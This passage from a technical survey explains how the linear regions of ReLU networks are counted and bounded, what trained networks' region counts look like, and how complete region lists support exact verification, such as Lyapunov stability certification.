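One run proves little, because a few patterns can survive by luck. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam therefore repeat the process with new random constraints. If a network has at most 2ʲ regions, the average number left after j + 1 constraints is at most ½, so at least one pattern survives in at most half of all runs on average. Suppose that patterns survive j + 1 constraints in a share ½ + δ of t runs, with δ positive. A standard tail bound then gives a confidence of at least

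1 − (e^(2δ) / (1 + 2δ)^(1 + 2δ))^(t/2)

that the network has more than 2ʲ regions. With 28 runs, for example, patterns must survive in at least 25 to give 95% confidence. If that happens after 16 constraints, the network has more than 2¹⁵ = 32,768 regions with 97% confidence.

The program imposes a parity constraint on k variables by adding 2ᵏ⁻¹ linear inequalities (16 for k = 5), each of which excludes one forbidden combination of their values. Whenever the solver finds a pattern, Serra and Ramalingam's algorithm, MIPBound, adds random parity constraints until one excludes that pattern. The solver then continues its search without restarting, so a whole run needs only one solver call.

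The lower bound is valid for any k, but a small k makes it weaker. Neighbouring regions usually differ in one neuron, and a constraint can separate them only if it includes that neuron. With 22 neurons, a constraint includes a given neuron 9% of the time for k = 2 and 23% of the time for k = 5. Neighbours therefore tend to survive or disappear together, so a run can lose all its patterns early even when the network has many regions. The method gives valid upper bounds only if k is half the number of neurons, which for 22 neurons would mean 1,024 inequalities per constraint.

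Serra and Ramalingam tested MIPBound on the MNIST networks from the earlier exact counts. Each network has 22 neurons in two hidden layers, and there are ten trained networks for each way of dividing the neurons between the layers. The domain is the box where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the median times that Serra and colleagues reported for exact counting on a 40-processor machine. The last column shows how much of the gap between the architecture's upper bound and the exact count closes when the bound also uses the trained weights.

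| Hidden layers | Time for exact counting | Gap closed by using the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 21 | 0.5 seconds | 73.1% |
| 5, 17 | 3.5 minutes | 3.9% |
| 11, 11 | 9 hours | 0% |
| 17, 5 | 44 hours | 1.8% |
| 19, 3 | 67 hours | 9.5% |
| 21, 1 | 10 hours | 98.3% |

In Serra and Ramalingam's experiments, MIPBound was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting on networks with many regions, but exact counting could be faster on those with fewer than 2¹² = 4,096. They plot MIPBound's times on an axis marked from 10 to 1,000 seconds, and exact counting's on one marked from 0.1 to a million. They say the bounds reach "similar orders of magnitude" to the exact counts but show the gap only in a plot, so the method is better for comparing networks than for estimating a total. Even k = 2 may be enough for comparisons, since the curves for k = 2 to 5 had very similar shapes across the architectures.

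### Exact counts on a line or a plane

We can count the regions along a line segment exactly without a solver, because the tree method only has to split intervals. Let s be the position along the segment. If a neuron's preactivation on an interval is α + βs, with β not 0, it crosses zero at s = −α/β, and the program splits the interval there if that point lies inside it.

For the three-neuron network, we can use the line y = 0.9 − 0.5x, with x as the coordinate, running from −2 to 4. The first-layer neurons switch at x = 0 and x = 1.8, dividing the segment into three intervals for the next layer.

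| Interval of x | Third preactivation | Crossing point | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | −0.1 − 0.5x | −0.2 | 011, 010 |
| 0 to 1.8 | 0.5x − 0.1 | 0.2 | 110, 111 |
| 1.8 to 4 | x − 1 | None inside | 101 |

This line meets five of the seven regions, the most any straight line can meet in this network. The line y = 5 meets only two.

Activation regions are convex, so a line enters each of them at most once, and the number of intervals along the line is a lower bound on the total number of regions. Affine pieces need not be convex, so a line can cross more intervals than there are pieces. For example, the function max(−y, min(0, −x)) has three affine pieces, but along the line y = 0.5x + 1 its formula changes from −y to 0, then to −x and back to −y. The line has four intervals because it enters the −y piece twice.

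The number of regions along a line does not determine the total number of regions. For example, two networks can each have four inputs and one layer of 16 neurons, with parallel hyperplanes in the first network and hyperplanes in general position in the second. A line that crosses all the hyperplanes at different points has 17 intervals in both networks, but the first network has 17 regions and the second has 2,517. Averaging over many lines, as *Expressivity Saturation* does with 200 random lines per run, gives a more reliable estimate of the average count per line, but it still doesn't give the total.

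Counting the regions on a plane, as SplineCam does, doesn't determine the total either, but it can show, for example, everywhere the network's formula changes among blends of three images.

### Counting patterns among sampled inputs

The simplest method is random sampling. Barring rounding errors, every pattern it finds exists, so the number of distinct patterns found is a lower bound on the total. The probability that m independent uniform samples all miss a region that fills a share p of the domain is (1 − p)ᵐ.

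The triangle 110 of the three-neuron network fills 0.125% of the square where x and y run from −10 to 10, so 1,000 samples miss it with probability 0.99875¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 29%. The other six regions almost always appear, so the average count is 6.7 instead of 7. Finding the triangle with 95% probability takes about 2,400 samples.

A larger domain makes the bias worse. If x and y run from −100 to 100, a set of 1,000 samples misses the triangle 99% of the time and regions 100 and 010 about 8% of the time each. The average count falls to about 5.8, although the square still contains all seven regions.

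With more inputs, small regions can make up most of the total. In Balestriero and LeCun's comparison, sampling found 611 of 631 regions with two inputs and 256 neurons, but only about a third with eight inputs. They advise against using sampling to estimate quantities that depend on small regions, such as the volume of the smallest one.

Sampling is still common in recent work. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (Dhayalkar, 2025) runs networks with two inputs on a uniform grid of 100,000 points in the square from −1 to 1 and treats each distinct activation pattern as a region. The grid points are about 0.006 apart, so the grid can miss regions thinner than that. The paper then connects any two patterns that differ in one neuron. The graph of all regions should be connected, but for four layers of 128 neurons the sampled graph had 4.4 separate parts on average,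 which Dhayalkar attributes to sampling too sparsely. Even a connected graph would not have shown that the list was complete. For example, the graph of the three-neuron network stays connected when the triangle is missing.

Sampled counts also cannot confirm an upper bound, because the regions they miss could push the true count above it. Dhayalkar proposes that L layers of n neurons with d inputs have at most C(n, 0)ᴸ + C(n, 1)ᴸ + … + C(n, d)ᴸ regions, and considers this confirmed because every sampled count is lower. For two inputs and two layers of six neurons, the formula gives 1 + 36 + 225 = 262. Serra and colleagues construct a network with the same architecture that has 352 regions, so the proposed bound is false.

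### Listing only the regions that matter

With a complete list of the regions in a small box, we can check a property for every input in that box. For example, we can check whether the network gives a different answer for any image within 0.01 of a given image in every pixel. The list can be short even for a large network, because most neurons may keep the same state throughout the box. If interval bounds rule out switching for all but ten neurons, the box contains at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activation regions.

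The number of regions in a small box is a poor guide to the number in the rest of the domain. The three-neuron network has four regions in the box from −½ to ½, which has an area of 1. Scaling by area would predict 1,600 regions in the square from −10 to 10, but there are only seven.

Another option is to list only the regions that contain data. The program computes the activation pattern of each data point and removes duplicates, so the list has at most as many regions as there are points. The list gives the exact formula for each point and shows which points share one. It can also show, for example, that half of the test images lie in regions without any training images. It does not cover the inputs between data points, where the network may use other formulas. For measuring how finely the network divides the space around the data, a density can be more useful than a list. *On the Local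 Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines a measure of how densely linear regions are packed near a given dataset.

If a probability distribution over activation patterns is available, a program can search for the most probable ones. The algorithm in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) keeps a limited set of first-layer patterns, finds the second-layer patterns that go with them, and continues layer by layer. The result approximates a highly probable subset of all patterns. This subset can support statements about typical behaviour, but it may omit a rare pattern on which the network fails.

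## How many regions trained networks have

Researchers have counted regions exactly only for small networks, most of them with fewer than ten inputs. These counts, together with theory about random weights, suggest that a fully connected network with few inputs, whatever its depth, usually has about as many regions over the whole input space as a single layer with the same total number of neurons.

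### Theory for random weights

Hanin and Rolnick developed this theory in two papers of 2019. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* proves that the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* extends the result to more dimensions. For N neurons and d inputs, with N at least d, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

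(TN)ᵈ / d!

for some constant T. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weights and biases come from a continuous probability distribution.
- The biases are spread out, so that no narrow range of values is very likely even when all the other weights are known. This rules out the common practice of starting with all biases at zero.
- The preactivations are not too steep on average as functions of the input.

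T depends on how concentrated the biases are and how steep the preactivations are. Depth affects T only by changing this steepness, which stays moderate under standard random initialisation if the layers are wide enough.

The case of one input shows why. Suppose all the weights before a neuron are fixed and only its bias b is random. The neuron's preactivation is g(x) + b, so it switches where g(x) = −b. Over a short interval of length h, g changes by about |g′(x)|h, and the neuron switches there only if −b is within the range of values g takes. If the probability density of b never exceeds B, the probability of a switch is at most about B|g′(x)|h. Adding these probabilities over an interval of length 1 gives at most BG switches per neuron on average, where G is the largest average slope. With N neurons, the interval therefore has at most NBG + 1 regions on average.

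The tent network escapes this limit because its slope doubles with every layer. Random weights rarely produce such slopes.

With d inputs, we can estimate how the number of regions grows by counting corners, the points where d boundaries meet. There are C(N, d) ways to choose d of the N neurons, or about Nᵈ/d! when N is large, and each choice produces only a limited number of corners per unit of volume on average. Each corner touches 2ᵈ regions, so the number of regions grows at the same rate as the number of corners.

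The theorem covers networks before training. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the number of regions stayed at this order of magnitude during training, even when a network had to memorise random labels.

### Exact counts and the one-layer formula

N hyperplanes in general position make R(N, d) regions, and this number also grows like Nᵈ/d!. We can therefore compare a deep network to a single layer with the same total number of neurons. We can't tell from the theorem how close the two counts are, because T can be larger or smaller than 1.

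Gaines and Bi counted every region of trained networks over the whole input space. The networks learned to separate three clusters of points, each drawn from a normal distribution centred at a random point in a cube. Each figure below is an average over five runs with four inputs. The last column divides the measured count by the one-layer formula.

| Hidden layers | Measured regions | One-layer formula | Product bound | Ratio |
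|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 73 | 163 | 256 | 0.45 |
| 3 of 4 | 228 | 794 | 4,096 | 0.29 |
| 4 of 4 | 448 | 2,517 | 65,536 | 0.18 |
| 2 of 8 | 2,245 | 2,517 | 26,569 | 0.89 |
| 3 of 8 | 9,341 | 12,951 | 4.3 million | 0.72 |
| 4 of 8 | 35,767 | 41,449 | 706 million | 0.86 |
| 2 of 16 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 6.3 million | 1.02 |
| 3 of 16 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.05 |
| 4 of 16 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 0.92 |

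For four layers of 16 neurons, the product bound is more than 60 million times the measured count, while the one-layer formula is only 9% too high. Two measured counts slightly exceed the formula, but by much less than the variation between runs. For two layers of 16, for example, the standard deviation was about 8,600 regions.

Depth made little difference when the number of neurons stayed the same. A network with 32 neurons had 42,243 regions with two layers of 16 and 35,767 with four layers of 8. Very narrow layers are an exception. A network with 16 neurons had 2,517 regions with one layer but only 448 with four layers of 4. With four inputs and four neurons per layer, a single inactive neuron removes a dimension for all later layers.

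The regions are also arranged much as they are in a single layer. In the networks with four layers of 16 neurons, regions had 7.85 neighbours on average, and 86% of them were bounded. The corresponding figures for a single layer of 64 neurons in general position are 7.86 and 88%.

The pattern also holds for other numbers of inputs. Gaines and Bi tested 24 combinations of two to five inputs and two to four hidden layers that had at least twice as many neurons in each layer as inputs. In all 24, the average region count was 0.6 to 1.3 times the number given by the one-layer formula. The highest ratio came from four layers of 16 neurons with three inputs, and the lowest from the same layers with five inputs.

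These networks had an easy task and only ten passes through the data (epochs), so their weights may have stayed fairly close to their random starting values. Gaines and Bi don't report region counts from before training, so their results don't show how much training changed the counts. The totals given earlier for Piwek and colleagues' two-spiral networks do allow that comparison. For 60 neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 1,831 regions. The networks' totals were about a third above that number before ordinary training and only 5% above it afterward.

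### Networks for practical tasks

Yarbrough and colleagues use the growth rate Nᵈ/d! to estimate the average running time of Hyperlyve, but their benchmark networks often have far fewer regions than the one-layer formula gives. Their counts cover only a bounded domain.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions in the domain | One-layer formula, whole space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 566,581 |
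| Stanford Bunny, 3D shape | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 18,473 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Rejoin, aerospace control | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

The Stanford Bunny network has 69% more regions than the formula gives, even though the count excludes regions outside the domain. So the formula is an estimate, not an upper limit. This network has to reproduce a detailed surface, which may explain why its boundaries bend and cross more often than those of a network that separates three clusters.

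The two networks with eight inputs show the opposite. LunarLander has fewer than the 1,013 regions that ten hyperplanes in general position would make in eight dimensions, and Rejoin has slightly fewer than the 6.5 million that 29 hyperplanes would make. Many of their neurons may never switch inside the domain, and many of the boundaries that do enter it may cross each other only outside it. These counts don't include regions outside the domain.

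More inputs don't always mean more regions in a fixed domain. Yarbrough and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 8 neurons as Lyapunov functions for an epidemic model, with between three and ten inputs. The number of regions ranged from 46 to 256 with no upward trend, while the one-layer formula for 24 neurons rises from 2,325 to 4.5 million. All the first-layer boundaries in these networks pass through the origin, where nobody is infected. Infection levels can't be negative, so the origin is a corner of the domain, and some of the boundaries probably touch the domain only there, without dividing it.

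The one-layer formula gives a reasonable guess, for planning, of the number of regions in the whole input space when the network has few inputs and wide enough layers. On a bounded domain with five or more inputs, it can be too high by many orders of magnitude, so a short trial run is more informative.

### How many regions a task needs

A network that can represent a function with many pieces does not necessarily learn one. *Expressivity Saturation* tested this on functions of one variable with a known number of pieces, using networks with three hidden layers of equal width. A fit counted as successful if its error was at most 0.02 at every point of a dense grid.

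The product bound allows up to 27 pieces for three layers of two neurons, so six neurons might be enough for a function with 16 pieces. But the smallest network that learned such a function had 144 neurons. For functions with 4 to 16 pieces, the smallest successful networks had between 108 and 150 neurons, and no network with up to 192 neurons learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces. The difficulty is in training as well as capacity, because the pieces must have the right slopes and lie in the right places.

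The same paper tracked region counts as networks with three layers of 32 neurons were trained on points in the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. The labels were random, so the networks could classify the training points only by memorising them, which was harder with more points. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training points | Before training | 10 epochs | 1,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
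|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 44 | 41 |

In every row, the count fell during the first ten epochs. With up to 2,000 points, it then rose above its starting value, and 500 points gave the most regions. That maximum is below the 4,657 regions that 96 straight lines can make in the plane. With 10,000 points, almost all the regions disappeared, leaving 41. Each neuron that switches somewhere in the square normally adds at least one region, so at most 40 of the 96 neurons still switched there.

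*Expressivity Saturation* describes this drop as the network using fewer regions as the task gets more complex. A simpler explanation is that training failed. The network has only 2,274 weights and biases, probably far too few to memorise 10,000 random labels, and the paper reports that it formed no effective decision boundary. When a network can't do better than guessing, an almost constant output is close to optimal and needs few regions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks use fewer regions for hard tasks they learn successfully.

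The size of the drop also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, the standard setup had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs. It used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead, the network had 962 regions, only 16% below the starting value, though the paper still calls this a collapse.

The initial region counts differed by at most about three across the five runs, which is surprisingly little for independently drawn weights. The runs may have shared their initial weights, in which case they give less information about the usual variation than five independent runs would.

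With three inputs, the decline was milder. Networks with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 12,657 regions in the cube from −1 to 1. After 100 epochs, they had 12,209 regions when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. In networks with three layers of 16 neurons, training on 10,000 points raised the count from 868 to 1,281, and training on 100,000 points lowered it to 608.

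### How the training method changes the count

An early study, *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020), compared the shapes of regions, for example by measuring the largest ball that fits inside each one. Networks trained with different optimisation techniques had completely different regions, even when they classified about equally well.

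*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares training with and without labels. Self-supervised methods need no labels because they train the network to give similar internal representations to two altered versions of the same image. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, also push the representations of different images apart. Self-distillation methods, such as SimSiam and BYOL, skip this step and use other means to keep the network from giving every image the same representation.

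The table gives region counts after 100 epochs of training on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. SplineCam counted the regions on a two-dimensional slice through three images from different classes.

| Method | Uses labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
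| Triplet loss | Yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | Yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | No | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | No | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | No | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
| BYOL | No | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods need substantially fewer regions for comparable accuracy. The final figures exaggerate this advantage, because every self-supervised network was less accurate than every network trained with labels. A fairer comparison uses an earlier stage of SupCon's training on MNIST, when it had about 7,200 regions and an accuracy of 83.7%. SimCLR reached almost the same accuracy with 4,297 regions, so SupCon had about 1.7 times as many, compared with 2.6 times in the final figures.

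The number of regions is also a poor guide to accuracy. On FashionMNIST, the network trained with triplet loss had about half as many regions as the ordinary classifier but was more accurate. MoCo was the least accurate network on both datasets, despite having the most regions of the self-supervised methods.

A sudden fall in the count may still be a useful warning during training. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component of SimSiam that normally keeps the representations from all becoming the same. By about step 150, only around 5% of the initial regions on the slice remained. The spread of the representations, which is the usual warning sign, began to shrink only around step 400.

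### Adding or removing regions on purpose

Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, try to create more regions near the training data. Within the region of the earlier layers that contains an input x, a neuron's boundary lies on a hyperplane at the distance

|z(x)| / ‖a‖

from x, where z(x) is the neuron's preactivation and a is its gradient with respect to the input. If a is fixed, a smaller preactivation brings the boundary closer. Their method adds a penalty on the size of the preactivations to the training objective. The penalty is strongest early in training and then fades, so that later training can concentrate on the task.

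The experiments used 500 points spread uniformly over a square and assigned to two classes. One network had five layers of 32 neurons, and the other had three such layers with skip connections. Each network was trained with and without batch normalisation, which rescales preactivations using their mean and spread over a batch of inputs. In all four settings, exact enumeration found more regions in the networks trained with the penalty, and their test accuracy was higher during most of training.

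The penalty doesn't guarantee this effect. Halving all of a first-layer neuron's weights and its bias halves both its preactivation and a, and leaves the boundary where it was. Training could therefore reduce the penalty without moving any boundaries. The increase in the small experiments suggests that boundaries did move there.

Wei and colleagues also tried the penalty on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. It raised accuracy early in training for four image models, and their final accuracy was similar or slightly higher. They did not count regions in these models. One of the four, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, uses smooth activation functions and has no finite list of linear regions, so the number of regions can't explain its improvement. Whatever does explain it might account for some of the gain in the other three.

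Having fewer regions can also be useful. It shortened the solving time in Plate and colleagues' optimisation problem and was associated with higher accuracy in Piwek and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. These experiments give no general reason to prefer either more or fewer regions.

### Where the data lie

Most regions of a network with more than a few inputs contain no data. Gaines and Bi trained a network with eight inputs and one layer of 128 neurons to predict California house prices. If the neurons' hyperplanes are in general position, the network has about 1.5 trillion regions. The dataset has 20,640 examples, so at most one region in 74 million contains one.

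To compare regions with and without data, Gaines and Bi listed 8 million regions of this network, about 0.0005% of the total. They then added any missing regions that contained at least one of 10,000 training points. They did the same for the last two hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 network. They could list every region for the last three hidden layers of an MNIST network, which have 8 neurons each.

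The regions that contained data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, while the average over all regions is at most 2d. Some of this difference would arise without training. A point is more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one, and large regions tend to have more sides. For random lines in the plane, the average region has four sides, but the region that contains a given point has π²/2, or about 4.9, on average.

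Region size may be only part of the explanation. Gaines and Bi recalculated all the regions of the MNIST layers after each epoch and found which regions contained the same 10,000 points. As training went on, more of the points lay in regions with relatively many neighbours. They tested only one network, so this is weak evidence for a general effect of training.

How often regions with data were unbounded also seemed to depend on the type of task. In the two image classifiers, they were unbounded more often than regions in general, while in the house-price network they were unbounded less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier concentrates its boundaries between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions, while a network that predicts a number has to fit the data points and so has more boundaries around them. With only three networks, other differences between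 them could also explain the contrast.

### Image-sized inputs

Nobody has measured the exact number of linear regions in an image network of ordinary width that takes pixels as inputs. The EMNIST counts by Drammis and colleagues come closest, but their largest networks had only 30 hidden neurons. Gaines and Bi studied only the last layers of their image networks, so their counts don't show how the earlier layers divide the space of images. Wei and colleagues describe enumeration as difficult in practice for models of the size used on ImageNet, and they report only accuracy and loss for those models.

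Hanin and Rolnick's theorem doesn't fill this gap. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem gives only the trivial bound of 2ᴺ. With more neurons than inputs, the bound is still very large. For 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the one-layer formula gives almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions. We don't know how many of them contain images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

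## Questions a finished list can answer exactly

A question about a whole network is usually hard because its formula changes from region to region. Each row of the list covers one region, where the formula is fixed, so we can answer the question there with a small calculation and then combine the answers from all the rows.

### Largest outputs, forbidden outputs and slopes

Finding the largest output on a bounded domain takes one LP per region. Each LP maximises the region's formula subject to the inequalities that define the region and the domain, and the largest of these maxima is the exact answer. The table shows this calculation for ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1) with x and y between −10 and 10.

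| Pattern | Output | Largest output | Where | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 100, 010, 110 | 0 | 0 | Everywhere | 0 |
| 101 | x − 1 | 9 | x = 10 | 1 |
| 011 | y − 1 | 9 | y = 10 | 1 |
| 111 | x + y − 1 | 19 | (10, 10) | √2 |

The largest output is therefore 19. An affine function on a bounded polyhedron reaches its maximum at a vertex, so a program that has stored the vertices can evaluate the formula at each one instead of solving LPs.

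Without a list, a program can search for the maximum by moving from region to region, but it may miss it. Plate and colleagues describe one such heuristic, published by Tong and colleagues in 2024. It solves the LP in the current region, moves to a neighbouring one and stops when the output no longer improves. It scaled better than standard mixed-integer solvers as networks grew. But if such a search started in region 000 of the example, where both neighbours also have the output 0, it would stop at 0 and miss the maximum of 19.

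Suppose that outputs of 18 or more are forbidden. For each region, we add the inequality "formula ≥ 18" to the region's own inequalities and use an LP to check whether any input satisfies them all. Only region 111 has a solution. There the added inequality becomes x + y ≥ 19, and the solutions form a triangle with corners (9, 10), (10, 9) and (10, 10). This triangle contains every input that produces a forbidden output, and it covers 0.125% of the square. The method also works for several outputs if linear inequalities describe the forbidden set. In a classifier, for example, "class 3 scores higher than class 5" is a single linear inequality.

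Vincent and Schwager run this check during RPM's walk, which can stop at the first violation. In 2022, they tested it on four of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. On the two networks that broke this rule, RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while three other methods took 0.7 to 6.7 seconds. On the two that obeyed it, RPM had to finish the walk, which took 20 and 32 seconds. An exact layer-by-layer method took about half as long.

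Finding the largest slope requires no LP. Within a region, the output changes fastest in the direction of the gradient, at a rate equal to the gradient's length. With several outputs, the maximum rate is the largest factor by which the matrix T stretches a vector. On a convex domain, the output changes between any two inputs by at most the distance between them times the largest of these rates over all regions with an interior. This holds because the straight segment between the inputs passes through finitely many regions.

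A common shortcut for bounding a network's steepest slope is to multiply the largest stretching factors of its weight matrices. For the ten-layer tent network, this gives 40⁵, or about 102 million, but the steepest piece has a slope of only 1,024. The product would be accurate only if every layer stretched its input as much as it can, which the layers of this network never do together.

### Comparing two networks

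Teuber and colleagues compare two networks by finding the regions of the first, then finding the regions of the second within each of those. Both networks are affine on each resulting piece, so their difference is too. Two LPs per output give the largest and smallest difference on that piece.

For example, the single neuron ReLU(x + y − 1), a possible simplification of the three-neuron network, agrees with it on 55% of the square and differs by up to 9 on the rest. The neuron's boundary cuts regions 101 and 011 in two, which makes nine pieces in the square. The two networks agree in the other five regions. In region 101, the difference is −y on one side of the cut and x − 1 on the other, and it reaches 9 on both sides. Region 011 is the mirror image.

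For classifiers, it may be enough that both networks always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues test this by dividing each piece according to which class the first network scores highest, then checking that the second network scores the same class highest. Both kinds of comparison can take exponential time. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves that testing whether two networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, like testing equality.

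Networks with nearly identical weights cause numerical trouble because their boundaries almost coincide and leave very thin pieces between them. In one case, the LP solver returned very different maxima for the same problem. Teuber and colleagues therefore use exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before they discard it.

### Sets of states for controlled systems

Some networks predict the next state of a physical system from its current state. A fixed point is a state that the network maps to itself, so in a region with the formula Tx + t it must satisfy Tx + t = x. Vincent and Schwager solve this equation for every region and keep the solutions that lie inside the region they were computed for. A fixed point is stable if repeated multiplication by T shrinks every vector towards zero.

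RPM can then work backwards from a small set around a stable point. It finds all the states that enter the set in one step, then those that enter it in two, and so on. Every state it finds eventually approaches the stable point. In one test, a single network with two inputs represented a taxiing aircraft with its camera and controller. Listing its 93,298 regions took 44 hours. RPM found two stable points and, after 51 backward steps, had found 13,805 polyhedra of states that lead to them. The listing would probably be much faster today, since Hyperlyve listed 280,217 regions of another taxiing network in 78 seconds.

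Answering a question can take hours even when the list is short. Vincent and Schwager's model of a pendulum had only 217 regions, but using it to compute a control invariant set took another ten hours with a separate toolbox. This set contains the states from which some choice of torque can keep the pendulum within given limits forever. It consists of 958 polyhedra in three disconnected parts. The result is exact for the network, but it applies to a real pendulum only as far as the network predicts the pendulum's motion correctly.

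### Proving that a system settles

Hyperlyve avoids this limitation because it works with the system's own equations. It lists the regions of a network that is a candidate Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If this number falls along every path the system can take, the system must settle at the resting point.

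Let V be the Lyapunov function and f(x) the system's velocity in state x. Along a path, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V. If V is a ReLU network, its gradient is a constant vector g in each region, so the rate is g·f(x), a sum of the components of f with fixed weights. Within a region, the only nonlinearity left is that of the system. Yarbrough and colleagues use three tests:

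1. V must be zero at the resting point.
2. V must be positive at every other vertex of every region. This is enough because V is affine on each region.
3. In each region, the largest value of g·f(x) must be negative, leaving out the resting point itself.

The third test is an LP only if f is affine. Otherwise, Hyperlyve puts a box around the region and computes an affine upper bound on g·f(x) over the box. An LP then maximizes this bound over the region. If the maximum is not negative, Hyperlyve halves the box and tries again, until it has proved the condition or found a counterexample.

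One of their test systems has the velocity (−x + xy, −y). Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. In the square from −10 to 10, we can first try |x| + |y|, a network with four neurons whose regions are the four quadrants. Where x and y are positive, the gradient is (1, 1), so |x| + |y| changes at the rate −x + xy − y. The rate is 80 at (10, 10), so the candidate fails.

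A steeper slope in the y direction solves the problem. For |x| + 10|y|, the rate in the same quadrant is −x + xy − 10y. This is affine in each variable when the other is fixed, so its maximum over the quadrant is at a corner. The rate is 0 at the resting point and −10, −100 and −10 at the other three corners. Where x is positive and y negative, the rate is −x + xy + 10y, and every term is negative. The other two quadrants are mirror images, so |x| + 10|y| passes all three tests.

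In practice, a learner finds the weights by fitting V to sampled states. Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every region that fails, and the learner continues training with these points added. For this system, the process took 8.3 seconds on average and produced a network with 73 regions. The first version of Hyperlyve, also by Yarbrough and colleagues, handled only networks with one hidden layer.

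Passing the tests in a box proves that a path reaches the resting point if it starts in the largest set of the form V < c inside the box, because V would have to rise for the path to leave that set. For |x| + 10|y|, this set is a diamond that fills 5% of the square. Paths that start elsewhere in the box can leave it. From (9, 9), x grows at a rate of 72 and soon exceeds 10, where V is untested. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, so the areas they report are not directly comparable with those of methods that certify only a set of the form V < c.

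### Hyperlyve against general verifiers

Yarbrough and colleagues also gave the same task to α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, two programs that verify networks without listing regions. They came first and second in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two could also use a data-centre GPU. The table gives times in seconds for candidates that are valid Lyapunov functions.

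| System | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Same system, larger domain | 2 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-joint robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
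| Epidemic model | 4 | 15.5 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 139.7 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 | over 1 hour | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Listing was clearly faster on the robot arm and the larger epidemic models. On the pendulum, Hyperlyve and Vibecheck were almost equally fast, and on the Lorenz system Vibecheck was faster. The number of regions may partly explain this. All the epidemic networks of this shape whose regions Yarbrough and colleagues listed had fewer than 300, while a Lorenz network had about 11,000.

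Yarbrough and colleagues attribute Hyperlyve's advantage to tighter bounds. The general verifiers have to bound V and the system's equations together, and these bounds become loose over a large domain. The results come from Hyperlyve's developers, who also chose the settings for α,β-CROWN. The results cover only small Lyapunov networks, so they provide little evidence about other verification tasks.

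With invalid candidates, the difference depended on how rare the violations were. Early in training, all three programs found a first counterexample for the Lorenz system in about two seconds. Hyperlyve kept searching and had found 221 after 11.8 seconds. Late in training, a candidate for the robot arm failed in only one region. Hyperlyve found the violation in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck reached the one-hour limit.

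### Discarding many regions at once

A verifier can often answer a single question without examining most of the regions. Suppose we want to know whether the three-neuron network's output ever exceeds 20 when x and y are both between −10 and 10. ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) are each at most 10, so the output is at most 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 in all seven regions.

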